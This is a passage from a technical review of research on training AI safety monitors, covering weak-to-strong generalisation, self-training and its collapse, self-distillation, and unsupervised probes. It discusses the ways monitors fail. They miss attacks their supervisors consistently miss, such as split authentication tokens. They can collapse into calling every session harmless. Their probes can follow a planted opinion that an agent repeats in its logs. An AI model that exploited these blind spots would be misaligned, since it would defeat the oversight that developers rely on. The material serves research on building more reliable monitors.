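EleutherAI repeated the text experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. It computed PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy. Of 25 datasets, four were so easy that supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models.

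Attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of EleutherAI's significance tests was conclusive (p = 0.135 for the average effect and 0.079 for a test based on ranks). Given how often it won, this suggests its few losses were comparatively large. EleutherAI points out that OpenAI had also seen little benefit with students and supervisors of roughly this size, so the result does not contradict the larger gains with GPT-4.

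A second version of the loss leaves the student's prediction unrounded in the target, which gives

L = (1 − α)CE(f, f_w) + αH(f),

where H is the entropy of the student's prediction. A fixed soft label from the student itself would give no training signal, but here the target moves with the prediction, so this is entropy minimisation with weak labels as the anchor. EleutherAI also tried a "confidence window", which drops every example on which the student is already confident and trains on weak labels for the rest. This reverses the usual practice of keeping only confident examples, and it prevents a weak label from directly pulling down a confident verdict. Neither version was convincingly better than plain training.

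EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new labels, then repeated the process. This could help because a student that is more accurate than its supervisor also produces better labels, and a copy that reproduced them perfectly would do no worse than the student. But for this pair of models, two rounds brought no consistent improvement once the weak labels had already drawn out the student's ability to do the task. EleutherAI adds that after many rounds the model might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task.

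Three methods based on the strong model's activations performed poorly compared with plain training, with occasional exceptions on single datasets. The researchers used the weak labels to fit simple classifiers to activations from the middle of Llama. They tried these classifiers as predictors, as a way to find and discard the 10% of weak labels that looked most doubtful, and as a source of replacement labels.

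EleutherAI suggests that plain training on weak labels may already draw out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap would consist of things the ceiling model learned from true labels, and better elicitation would not close it. That would fit the finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that models learn new abilities from large sets of true labels. EleutherAI also notes that training doesn't show whether a student has generalised as intended, so even one that has needs checking against something more reliable than the weak supervision.

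### How a student can correct its labels

Sometimes a student cannot improve on its labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses film reviews to show when this happens. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it uses "horrible" more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then reproduces the rule exactly, including its mistakes, and is useless on reviews with neither word.

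A student that starts from a good representation of meaning improves on the rule in two ways. It can correctly classify reviews that the rule mislabelled (pseudo-label correction) and reviews that the rule left unlabelled (coverage expansion). The researchers explain this through neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. Suppose the rule labels a positive review negative because it praises a "horrible" villain. Many paraphrases of the review will lack that word or contain a better one, and the student learns the right answer for those. If it tends to give paraphrases the same answer, it cannot reproduce the rule's mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

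How far correction can go depends on a quantity c, called the expansion. If the student is right about 40% of the correctly labelled reviews in a class and c is 0.85, the neighbours of those reviews must include at least 34% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and with some further conditions, the researchers prove that

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c),

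where α is now the supervisor's error rate in that class. Without any expansion, c is zero, and the bound is just the sum of the two error rates.

They tested the theory with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. The table gives the worst of five training runs, with the bound calculated from the simple formula.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
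|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with those labels | 12% | 29% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on student's error | 9% | 37% |
| Student's actual error on those reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews without a label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected its supervisor's errors only on negative reviews, where expansion was high and the supervisor was already mostly right. On positive reviews, the student was slightly worse than a rule based on two words. The same imbalance could be serious in a monitor, because a student might correct most of its supervisor's false alarms and improve overall accuracy while still missing every attack the supervisor missed.

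The theory also implies that a student can't correct mistakes its supervisor makes consistently across similar examples. If a supervisor misses an attack in one wording but catches it in most others, the student can learn from the correctly labelled neighbours. But a supervisor that doesn't recognize a split authentication token as dangerous will miss every version, and the student will learn the same mistake. A developer could try to measure expansion beforehand, but the researchers needed true labels to do this, and GPT-4 to write some of the neighbouring reviews.

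### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a more striking result for models that predict a number. Under their assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree:

D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor),

where D is the average squared difference between two sets of scores. The student must choose from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. In the simplest version, the true function is in the set as well, and the student finds the function closest to the supervisor's.

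The proof is mostly geometry, in which each function is a point. The supervisor lies outside the student's set, and the student is the point in the set nearest to it. Because the set is convex, the line from the student to the supervisor meets the line from the student to the truth at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, extended to wider angles, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

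Suppose two sessions, A and B, are equally harmful, each with a true score of 0.8. A weak supervisor scores A 0.9 and B 0.3. The student represents both sessions as the same kind of attack, so it has to give them the same score. The closest fit to the supervisor's two labels is their average, 0.6.

- The supervisor's error is (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13.
- The disagreement between student and supervisor is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09.
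- The student's error is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04, which is exactly 0.13 − 0.09.

The student is further from the truth on A than the supervisor was, but much closer on B.

A developer can measure disagreement without true labels, but that measurement alone can't certify a monitor that no one can check, because the result depends on the student's set containing the truth. Suppose the sessions only look alike, and the supervisor's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are exactly right. The student still scores both at 0.6 and still disagrees with the supervisor by 0.09, but the disagreement is all error. A developer who saw only the two sets of scores could not tell this case from one in which the sessions really are alike.

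The original theorem does not cover classification, which is what most monitors do. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They also relax the convexity requirement, which real neural networks generally don't meet, by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the student can do in classification. It concludes that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

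The theorem guarantees no gain from self-training. If a monitor trains on its own scores and reproduces them exactly, the student and supervisor are the same function, so their disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero. The actual gain is also zero, for the same reason that unaltered soft labels give no training signal.

Self-training can still help, but the useful versions change the labels or leave some out. Suppose a monitor scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.3, and the developer keeps only the more confident score, rounds it up to 1 and trains the monitor on it. The monitor is no longer fitting its own outputs, so the earlier zero no longer follows. If the two sessions have enough in common, training on A might raise the scores to 0.95 and 0.6. If the true score were 0.8 for both, the error would fall from 0.13 to 0.03. If both sessions were nearly harmless, with a true score of 0.1,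 the same update would raise the error from 0.34 to 0.49.

### Choosing when to use the weak label

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict when a strong model's own answer is right, and use the weak label only when it probably isn't. They had Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, answer questions from ARC, a set of science questions, and compared its answers with the true ones. From these results they trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. On a new task, if the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

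adjusted label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions.

A weak label of 0.6 among neighbours that average 0.1 becomes 0.55, so this step changes little on any one question.

The researchers used GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors on three of the datasets from the OpenAI experiment. The table gives PGR.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Weak labels only | With confidence loss | Selective labels |
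|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

Selective labels performed best in every comparison. In one case, the confidence loss left the student worse than GPT-2, its own supervisor, which shows the risk of reinforcing a student's confidence without checking whether it is justified.

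Choosing labels helps, but by less than the headline comparison implies, because the selective method had true labels for the ARC questions and the other methods did not. As a control, the researchers trained a student to predict what it knew about ARC while it learned from weak labels, but never used those predictions to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, accuracy on SciQ was 88.1% for plain training, 90.0% for this control and 90.6% for the full method. The extra training alone therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on SciQ, about two-thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA.

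The classifier's usefulness also depends on how similar the new task is to ARC. Its AUROC for separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.79 on both BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while a classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.69. The researchers take this to mean that the classifier generalises to some degree, which is fair for the easier tasks. A monitor's developer would want the classifier to work on unfamiliar attacks, which may differ from the staged ones as much as arithmetic does from science questions.

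Other researchers filter the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates before training when the weak teacher can be trusted, which avoids the need for several teachers or many training stages. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most valuable parts of a noisy dataset based on where examples lie relative to the decision boundary. It uses them to train models that score the steps of biological reasoning, which is closer to reviewing an agent's actions than answering yes-or-no questions is.

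### Critics instead of labellers

A weak supervisor may be unable to tell whether a session is harmful but still notice that a command decodes a string nobody has looked at. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak model for comments like this. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't have to know the right answer as long as its comments help the strong model improve.

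Jin and colleagues first tried this without training, on hard science questions (GPQA Diamond), prompts with precise formatting instructions (IFEval) and 60 competition mathematics problems (AIME). The table shows the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Test | Strong model alone, 1 attempt | With weak critic, 1 attempt | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With weak critic, 16 attempts |
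|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems itself, so a model can apparently be useful as a critic on problems it often gets wrong. But the improvement on AIME is two problems out of 60. The figures for 16 attempts count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt.

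The critique's contribution is also unclear, because the comparison has no condition in which the strong model revises its answer without one. In another test, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and, where they found one, reused it for every attempt at that question. On IFEval, 16 attempts with these worst critiques still succeeded on 88.0% of prompts, compared with 77.8% for the strong model alone. Much of the gain on IFEval may therefore come from the chance to revise. On GPQA, the worst critiques removed the entire benefit, leaving the result at 83.3%.

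The researchers then trained the strong model to do without the critic. The model writes an answer, and the same model computes its probabilities for each token of that answer twice, with and without the critique in view. Training moves the second set of probabilities towards the first:

L = Σ KL(p(· | question, answer so far) ‖ p(· | question, critique, answer so far)),

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. This is self-training with an outside hint. The model is its own teacher, but the critique makes the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, which gives the training something to learn from.

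On IFEval, average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level at the end of training. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but the final checkpoint scored 39.3%. Picking the peak checkpoint requires true labels, and with so few questions, some of the peak gain is probably luck, so the evidence of improvement on reasoning tasks is weak.

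The training still needs true labels. Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. They report no training run that used the same checks without critiques, so their results can't separate the critic's contribution from the answer key's. The correctness check would also be easier to pass by luck for a monitor, whose verdict is either "harmful" or "harmless". A worthless critique that made the monitor answer at random would pass half the time. A developer could run the check on staged attacks, whose labels are known, but the monitor would then learn only from critiques that helped it catch attacks someone had already thought of.

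## Self-training and a stronger teacher compared

Developers can train a monitor on its own labels or on those of a more capable model. To choose between them, they need to know whether self-training can give the monitor new abilities or only bring out those it already has. If it can add abilities, a laboratory could keep improving its monitors without a stronger model. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check every answer and see which problems a model learns to solve and which it can no longer solve.

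### The sharpening account

Sharpening makes a model more likely to give answers it already favours, without teaching it new ones. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this means for a model rewarded whenever its answer matches its own majority vote. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from checking answers.) Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for drifting from the current model. The next model that best satisfies this reward gives the majority answer with probability

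p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. As with repeated voting, if the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong.

He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of its original answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

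Self-improvement can achieve more where checking an answer is easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The right combination is hard to find but takes only one calculation to check. In a study by He and colleagues, models proposed solutions and then judged them, and training used those judgements as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%, although the untuned version improved with only one of two checking prompts.

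A monitor doesn't automatically have this gap, because its verdict is already a check on another system's work. A developer can create the gap by giving the monitor more help when it labels than when it runs, as Martin and Roger did by letting Qwen3 reason before labelling. With attacks, the gap may be reversed, since a model may be able to write a disguised attack that it can't detect.

### A matched comparison in mathematics

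Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran the most careful comparison of self-training with a stronger teacher. They started from Qwen3-8B and trained it in several ways, each for three rounds of 256 problems from the same stream, keeping about the same number of worked solutions in each case:

- **Majority vote.** Qwen wrote eight solutions to each problem and trained on those that agreed with the most common answer.
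- **True answers.** Qwen trained on its own solutions that reached the correct answer, a method called STaR.
- **Teacher.** Qwen trained on correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI.
- **Majority vote as a reward.** Qwen learned by reinforcement, which also makes solutions that lose the vote less likely.

The second and third conditions are the best matched, because both used true answers to choose solutions and they differed mainly in which model wrote the solutions. The test was 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 attempts at each. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as improved if its success rate rose significantly above the untrained model's rate, which they measured over 1,408 attempts.

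| Training | Accuracy, before → after | Improved, of 10 never solved before | Improved, of 12 solved 1–5 times | Improved, of 38 solved more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | 18.0% → 21.3% | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, run 2 | 17.8% → 16.3% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, run 3 | 17.9% → 18.6% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| True answers | 17.7% → 19.5% | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote as a reward | 17.6% → 19.2% | 0 | 1 | 11 |
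| Teacher, run 1 | 18.0% → 31.0% | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 2 | 17.7% → 32.4% | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 3 | 17.7% → 33.5% | 2 | 6 | 25 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, the teacher improved results on 8 to 11 per run, and self-training on 0 to 2. In a regression that accounted for the teacher's larger overall effect, the teacher still multiplied the odds of solving these problems by a further factor of about 6.8.

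The result for the ten problems that the model had never solved is inconclusive. Across all runs, the teacher improved performance on five of them and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). "Never solved" here means no successes in 1,408 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%.

The problems in the last column matter more for monitors than the rare ones. Qwen could already solve them some of the time, so sharpening ought to be enough. The teacher still improved Qwen's results on 25 or 26 of the 38, while majority voting did so on 17 in one run and on only three or four in the others.

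Qwen may already have had some of the ability that the teacher seemed to add. In *Respecting Self-Uncertainty in On-Policy Self-Distillation for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 65% on AIME 2025 with no extra training when it used its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering. An 8-billion-parameter model that starts at 18% was probably answering without that mode, or without enough room to use it. The student picked up its teacher's habit of writing long solutions, so the teacher may partly have taught it to reason at greater length. Using a copy of Qwen in thinking mode as another teacher would have helped to separate new ability from ability that Qwen already had.

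Xu and colleagues also counted how many problems went from solved to unsolved after self-training. They chose 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time. Training on true answers led to 106 such losses and training on majority votes led to 88, compared with a median of 8 for a model with no training. More than half of the losses involved a larger change in success rate than any the untrained model showed by chance. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses.

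These counts overstate how much a model would forget on ordinary problems, since the researchers picked problems that a model could easily get either right or wrong. They also can't be used to compare self-training with the teacher, because Xu and colleagues left out the losses of the teacher's student. Many of that student's answers were so long that they hit the length limit.

### Why the study needed an untrained control

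The figure of 8 came from a frozen control, a copy of Qwen that received no training but took every test. Without it, chance changes would have looked like learning and forgetting. When Xu and colleagues gave the frozen model the same 200 problems twice, with one answer per problem each time, it failed nine that it had solved the first time and solved six that it had failed. The results differed even though they had set the model to choose its most probable words, because a server that handles requests in batches doesn't always produce the same output.

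Chance also makes models appear to gain new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts. It has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first test and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the second. A quarter of such problems would therefore appear newly solvable without any training. In the second test, the frozen model solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had failed in the first, a rate of 28%. The corresponding rates for the three runs of majority-vote training were 36%, 17% and 19%.

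Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains, but the false-gain rate was still 5.8% when the researchers compared eleven evaluations of the untrained model with one another. They therefore pooled the evaluations and tested each problem against the pooled rate. This method found no improvements in any of the eleven evaluations.

Safety test results need the same care. Xu and colleagues checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A test with 10 prompts suggested a drop of 10 points. Three repetitions with 50 prompts gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so they concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. Even half that change would matter in a deployed system.

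### Collapse under self-reward

Self-training might add more if it continued past three rounds. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried longer training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of 32. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the three training sets, the peak was about as high as with training on true answers.

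On the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply. The model's reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Its answers all agreed with each other, which earned the highest possible reward.

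For a monitor, the equivalent would be to call every session harmless. This would be harder to notice than in mathematics, because the monitor would still be right about nearly every session. To notice it, a developer would have to track during training how often the monitor detects staged attacks.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to stop early, using a small set of true answers to find the peak. The second is to take all the labels from the original model instead of updating them, which kept training stable and reached similar accuracy. The last is to train on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. They could pick these problems without true labels, by how strongly the model's answers agreed. However, a monitor trained only on its easiest sessions would see few disguised attacks.

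He et al. tested five kinds of self-reward and varied four training settings for each. Performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, models collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How they failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, and rewarding low average entropy, as SIRL does, made the text repetitive.

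Collapse also depended on the number of different problems. Over 600 steps, training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues think that a model can settle on answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set pushes it to change its general behaviour. This makes self-training less attractive for monitors, because one of its main advantages is that it can use every session in the logs.

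*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to the way training on one problem affects the model's answers to others. Removing the direction of change that the problems shared prevented one kind of collapse, but in a full network the instability then moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered. Labels seem to help more. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which majority-voted items are worth labelling properly, and an idealised "oracle" strategy substantially reduced collapse. This shows that finding the wrong votes helps, but a developer without true labels would not know which votes are wrong.

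### Can wrong votes cancel out?

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that self-training does more than sharpen each answer separately, because a model learns from many problems at once using the same parameters. They found that a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on whether it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong labels do.

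The combined push of 25 wrong labels is about √25 = 5 times that of a single label if they push in unrelated directions, and 25 times if they all push in the same direction. Correct labels mostly share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors but may not outweigh errors that follow a pattern.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by adding errors to true labels for a small Qwen3 model and measuring the cosine between the resulting updates and those from unaltered labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and a negative cosine means training would make the model worse. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

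| Source of the labels | Share of labels that were wrong | Cosine with the update from true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels with errors chosen by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels with errors chosen by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Majority voting's mistakes were scattered, so they did almost no harm to the direction of the update. The scattering also allowed the model to correct some answers that most of its votes had got wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer became right on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as chance would produce. Earlier, He and colleagues had also found that training on problems where the model's favoured answers were mostly wrong could still fix its answers to unseen problems.

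Even so, true labels did better. Over the 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers to a standard set of 500 problems rose 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from the model giving the majority answer more often, as sharpening predicts. The training runs used one model and were too short to settle whether collapse is avoidable. The researchers also found that labels from the original model, one of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies, contributed far less to learning than fresh labels did, so this more stable option may also be slower.

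The theory is plausible, but less encouraging for monitors than for mathematics. A mathematical mistake can lead to many different wrong answers, whereas a monitor that misses an attack always gives the same wrong verdict. Attacks that use the same disguise will also tend to fool it for the same reason. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect self-generated labels to fail where many errors share a cause.

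### The same model with extra information

A developer without a stronger model could try to make one by copying the student and giving the copy information that the student doesn't have. Jin and colleagues gave the copy a weak model's critique. The more common version, on-policy self-distillation, trains the student in the same way but gives the copy a worked solution instead.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, checked each step of this process on three Qwen3 models. The copy certainly used the solution. It solved far more of the hard problems on which the model had failed 12 times out of 12, and it recovered more often from a mistake partway through an answer. But the students learned less from it than from a copy that had seen only the problem:

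| Model size | Copy's accuracy on hard problems, without → with solution | Copy's recovery from errors, without → with solution | Student's advantage when its teacher had not seen the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% → 40.5% | 48.5% → 74.5% | 1.4 points |
| 4 billion | 1.1% → 64.2% | 66.0% → 88.5% | 15.2 points |
| 8 billion | 0% → 58.6% | 63.0% → 88.5% | 8.6 points |

The advantage for the smallest model could be chance. For the two larger ones, the gain came mainly from the teacher's thinking mode, which the student didn't use. The student learned to do more of what the model could already do when it reasoned at length. Martin and Roger's monitors improved for much the same reason. Reasoning time is therefore a useful substitute for a stronger teacher when a developer wants a fast monitor, but it doesn't teach the monitor to recognise anything the model couldn't already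 recognise by reasoning.

Giving the copy the solution did not make it better at spotting mistakes. This is the finding most relevant to monitoring, because a monitor has to spot mistakes in an agent's actions. Qiu and Agarwal gave the copy the start of an answer, cut off before or after the first error, and asked whether the reasoning so far was correct. With the solution, it flagged only 13–25.5% of the starts that contained an error, and the two larger models did worse than without it. Between 3% and 21% of the copy's replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, which explains some of the failures but not most. The copy could apparently reach the right answer by following the solution, without detecting where the student had gone wrong.

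Extra information can also change a student's manner along with its accuracy. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, found that a copy that had seen the solution preferred short, confident answers and discouraged phrases such as "wait", with which a model starts to check its work. Their remedy uses two copies, one shown a correct solution and the other an incorrect one, and rewards each token by

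½ log(p₊ / p₋),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two copies give it. If both give "wait" a probability of 0.05, the reward is zero, so training no longer discourages checking. If a correct step gets 0.6 from the first copy and 0.3 from the second, the reward is about 0.35. This improved accuracy on mathematics and word puzzles without a runaway increase in length. It requires someone to know which solutions are correct, however.

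Two other refinements suggest that the extra information has some value. Qiu and Agarwal tested a version that discounts the part of the copy's signal that comes from the solution alone. Students gained 0.7–1.9 points with this version, whereas they lost 1.9–3.6 points with the standard method. Ke and colleagues gave less weight to tokens on which the copy had high entropy. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B was 67.2%, compared with 66.6% for standard self-distillation and 65.6% before training. The difference is small, and the method also used true answers to decide which responses to encourage.

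This kind of self-distillation offers little for a monitor that answers only "Yes" or "No". A copy told that a session is a staged attack would answer "Yes", which would teach the student no more than the label could. The method could add more if the monitor wrote out its reasons, since the copy could then indicate which steps to change. But the copy would have to recognise faulty reasoning, which it did badly in mathematics.

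### Unreliable recognition and missing recognition

None of these experiments trained a safety monitor, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of self-trained and teacher-trained monitors with matched data. Self-training could work better for monitoring than for mathematics, because a monitor may only need to apply a concept it already has, while solving a competition problem can require a chain of steps that the model almost never produces. Whether the monitor has the concept will depend on the kind of harm.

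A monitor is unreliable at recognising a harm if it flags some versions of an attack but misses others that are no less dangerous. Self-training can help if the monitor is usually right and its mistakes are scattered, but a teacher may do better. In Xu and colleagues' study, using a teacher improved Qwen's performance on many more of the problems it could already sometimes solve, and the results varied much less between runs.

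If a monitor scores every version of a harm like ordinary work, it doesn't recognise that harm at all. Self-training then only makes it surer of its "harmless" verdicts, so the correction has to come from a teacher, a description in the prompt or labelled examples. In mathematics, learning from other problems sometimes changed a model's wrong votes, so training on other attacks might help too, but a developer could not count on it.

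A developer can often find out which case applies by staging one kind of attack in many forms and measuring the monitor's AUROC against similar harmless sessions. If it is near 0.5, the developer can let the monitor reason first, or describe the technique in the prompt, and measure again. If the AUROC then rises well above 0.5, the monitor can label sessions with that help and train on those labels to work without it. If it stays near 0.5, the monitor's own labels contain almost no information about that harm, and the developer needs another source of labels. Counting successes over many attempts, as researchers do in mathematics, won't work here, because a monitor that guesses at random will eventually call any attack harmful.

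The developer could use the same staged attacks to compare the methods. It would train copies of one monitor on the same sessions, giving each copy either the monitor's own immediate verdicts, its verdicts after reasoning, or a stronger model's verdicts. Each method would need several runs, since majority voting in mathematics helped in one run and hurt in another. The test should include kinds of attack that were absent from training and, as in *Phantom Gains*, repeated evaluations of an untrained copy. It should also count the attacks each monitor caught before training but missed afterwards, because a higher average could hide those losses.

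## Does the model's confidence track harm or something else?

A monitor trained on its own judgements can learn the wrong thing even if it has the ability to detect harm. The training reinforces confident or consistent verdicts, but these may track other properties of a session, such as its length or whether the agent claims to have permission. The case for trusting confidence is that the prompt names the property the developer wants, and capable models often represent this property strongly. Results on simple facts support this case. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes on Llama 2 without labels, and the probes were 99% accurate on statements about which country a city is in. On two harder datasets, covering common-sense causes and whether one sentence implies another, accuracy was between 48% and 59%,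 close to guessing.

### Any feature can satisfy the consistency loss

CCS rewards a probe for giving confident, opposite scores to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Google DeepMind, 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this reward has no special connection to knowledge.

The proof is short. Take any yes-or-no property of a question q, and let h(q) be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe that gives the "Yes" version p⁺ = h(q) and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Its two loss terms are

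consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0,

confidence: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]² = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0.

The second term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always zero. The total loss is therefore the lowest possible, whatever the property. For example, a probe that classified sessions as harmful based only on whether they began on a Tuesday would also achieve this loss.

A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Suppose a probe scores the two versions 0.9 and 0.2. Changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the verdict but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The researchers' corrected confidence term, which takes whichever probability is closer to 0 or 1 and squares its distance from that value, also stays at 0.01. Reversing the verdicts on any set of questions therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so every possible labelling has a probe with the same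 loss as the original.

The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can use only what the model's activations encode, which may not include the day of the week. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation method, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated that she thought the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose her opinion at random. They then trained 50 CCS probes from different starting points to find the sentiment of the reviews. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along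 which data vary most and ignores consistency, had the same problem. A probe trained on true labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the correct labels.

The probes ignored the review, but they may not have represented Alice's beliefs either. The researchers point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the word for the answer.

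In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, while the rest answered correctly. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and a developer without labels would have had no principled way to choose between them.

An instruction-tuned model was more resistant. The researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the model's probes tracked it as clearly. This is encouraging because monitors are often instruction-tuned, but an agent can also repeat a false claim in its logs.

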